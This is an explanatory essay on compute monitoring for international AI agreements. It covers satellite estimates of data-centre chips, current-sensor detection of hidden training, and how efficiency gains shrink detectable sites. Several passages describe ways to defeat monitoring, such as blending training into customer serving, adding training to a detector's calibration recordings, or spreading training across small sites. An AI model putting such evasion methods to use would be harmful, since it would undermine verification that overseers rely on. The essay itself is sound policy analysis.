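Epoch AI's researchers estimate how many chips a data center holds by first counting the cooling units on its roof or beside it and measuring their fans. This indicates how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the computers use. The researchers then work out which chips the owner was probably buying a few months earlier, and divide the total power by the power each chip needs.

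Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus, a large site in Memphis, its estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Errors can be larger if researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they initially mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

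Mistaking one chip for another can matter as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI believes that it uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which would give it the computing power of 81,000 H100s. If it used H100s instead, it would hold about 170,000 of them, by the rule of thumb of 1,000 per megawatt, and the building might look the same from above. Counting fans is therefore most useful when the observer also knows which chips the owner has been able to buy, which is hard to know in China because of smuggling.

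### From computing power to its use

A site's capacity limits what its owner can train there. AI researchers measure training in operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. If Horinger's chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations, enough for a large training run, in about 24 days. But the owner could instead use the chips to answer customers' questions during that time, and an observer couldn't tell the difference by looking at the cooling fans.

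It can also be hard to tell who is using a site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs from cloud companies, often under secret terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind 1.6 million. DeepMind's range, 1.0 to 2.5 million, is wider than OpenAI's because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

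OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving customers and research in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A rival that assumed all this computing power went into one model would overestimate that model's size. It would also miss the experiments, where a new method would first appear.

Large developers can hide training among their other work. Running at 30% of theoretical speed, all of OpenAI's chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in just over a day, and 1% of them could have done it in under four months. No satellite could distinguish a run using 1% of the chips from the company's other computing.

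### Sensors on site

Seeing how a developer uses its chips requires access to the site or to the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats finding chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate problems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. They did not have a working system, and they expected that states could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence by recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers.

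| Method | What it would show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some features are common, but using them to check a rival poses unsolved problems |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Proposed, with design problems still open in 2025 |
| Recording a cluster's outside traffic | Evidence for checking declared work | Proposed in 2026 |
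| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Researchers have tested detectors on individual chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Governments could start soon, but the results depend on how loyal the staff are |
| Spying | Potentially all of these | Long established, but its findings are hard to show to others |

Electrical current sensors have some of the most encouraging results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, such as answering questions, and then looked for departures from that pattern. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which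 the chip alternated between permitted work and training, typically within three seconds.

For a site with such sensors, the detection lag would shrink from months to seconds. But Kimpson tested the method on a small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The method also sets its alarm level from recordings that must contain only permitted work. Adding about a minute and a half of training to half an hour of these recordings made one kind of hidden training undetectable, without causing false alarms that could have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recordings.

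False alarms are another problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each chip at a 100,000-chip site triggered false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could respond only when thousands of chips triggered alarms together, as would happen in a large training run, but they would then miss small runs.

Even perfect sensors would cover only the sites that a state has opened to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on supervising known sites than on finding hidden ones. They also expect finding hidden sites to be the first task to become unworkable as dangerous models need fewer chips.

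### How capability escapes the count

The amount of compute used to train a model is an unreliable guide to what it can do. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model.

Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Estimates of the reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows what this would mean for a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today, assuming the developer wants to finish training in 90 days and its chips run at 30% of their theoretical speed and use about a kilowatt each.

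| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in two years | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 22,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,400 | 2.4 megawatts |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 85 | 85 kilowatts |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 | 6 kilowatts |

With the compute required today, the site would be large enough for satellites to find. If that requirement fell 3-fold a year, the site would be well below their detection limit within two years, and if it fell 16-fold a year, the chips would fit in a few equipment racks in an ordinary office. The higher rates may not last or apply to every capability. But a lagging state is usually trying to match something the leader has already done, and copying known methods may reduce its compute needs more than the leader can reduce its own at the frontier.

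An agreement that bans training above a fixed number of operations would permit more dangerous models every year as training methods improve. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to guess how fast methods were improving, and a low enough limit would cover thousands of harmless projects.

A leader with more chips can use the same efficiency improvements as its rivals to build a stronger system, so computing power is still good evidence of who is likely to be ahead. But it is much weaker evidence that a rival cannot reach a particular capability. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a hidden, fixed stock of chips is a shrinking share of the world's total. Even so, more efficient methods let its owner do more with those chips each year.

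Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. A model that looked harmless in a brief test may do much better with a hundred times the computing power. This extra computation happens after training, when the chips appear to be serving customers, so a sensor built to detect training would not flag it.

Distributed training avoids the need for one large site. Suppose slow connections between sites doubled the number of chips a state needed, from the 22,000 in the first row of the table to 44,000. At about 1,000 chips per site, it would have 44 sites of roughly one megawatt each, far too small for satellites to find reliably. But the project would need many more staff and a lot of traffic between sites, so spies and informants would have more chances to discover it.

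A state that steals a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. It still needs chips to run it, and the number of chips it has limits how many copies it can run at once. Compute monitoring is therefore better at showing how widely a state could use a powerful model than whether it has one. This information is useful for assessing military planning or automated research, where the number of copies matters a good deal, but it may not matter at all for a single cyberattack.

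### Who can see whom

A lagging state such as China can get a fairly good view of the race leader's buildings without spying. American companies report their spending to investors, and local governments often publish permits that list generators, buildings and power capacity. Memphis's utility released a satellite picture marking the substations at the Colossus site.

Building a data center takes about two years, so lagging states get early notice of how much computing power the leader will have. The news arrives gradually, which leaves time for talks. But a breakthrough in methods requires no construction. If OpenAI's researchers found a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, nothing would change at the site in Abilene. Lagging states can therefore see the leader's capacity grow, but they have to guess what the leader is learning to do with it.

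The leader's view of the lagging state has different gaps. China's smaller stock of chips gives the United States a useful ceiling for estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the Horinger site at 7% of the largest American one. However, smuggling makes that ceiling less certain, and publicly available permits are less common in some countries than in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that even the number of chips sold to China before the export controls is uncertain, because chipmakers sold the same models worldwide.

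The leader is also more likely to worry about hidden sites if a dangerous model needs few chips. Failing to find a site is fairly reassuring if the model needs 22,000 chips, but it is very weak evidence that no site exists if the model needs only 85.

Each side could therefore offer information that the other cannot observe. The lagging state could declare where its chips are, including the smuggled ones, and in return the leader could let outside evaluators follow its unreleased models. The lagging state might refuse, since a list of its sites would also help anyone planning sabotage.

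### Which disclosures monitoring can back up

Claims about construction are the easiest to check. If both governments agreed to stop building large data centres, each could watch the other's sites by satellite and notice within months if work resumed. Such a freeze would address the problem in Gan's model, where a pause in AI development becomes harder to keep as both sides keep adding computing power. It would not stop either side from putting better chips into existing buildings.

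Monitoring can also catch some exaggeration, but it is less able to expose a state that hides its strength. At 30% of theoretical speed, Horinger could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If Huawei claimed to have trained a model there with ten times as many, American analysts would know that the claim was false, much as satellite photographs exposed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. If Huawei claimed to have used only a tenth of the site's capacity for training, analysts could not check this from outside.

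Verifying a promise to stop training while continuing to serve customers requires sensors inside the data centres, because power use might barely change. Even then, the promise would be credible only for declared sites. Confirming that no secret project exists is harder still, and inspectors reporting honestly would have to state how large a project they could have missed.

Counting chips cannot confirm that an unreleased model can automate research or that it behaves dangerously. A lagging state warned of such a model can use monitoring only to check whether the leader has enough computing power for the warning to be true.
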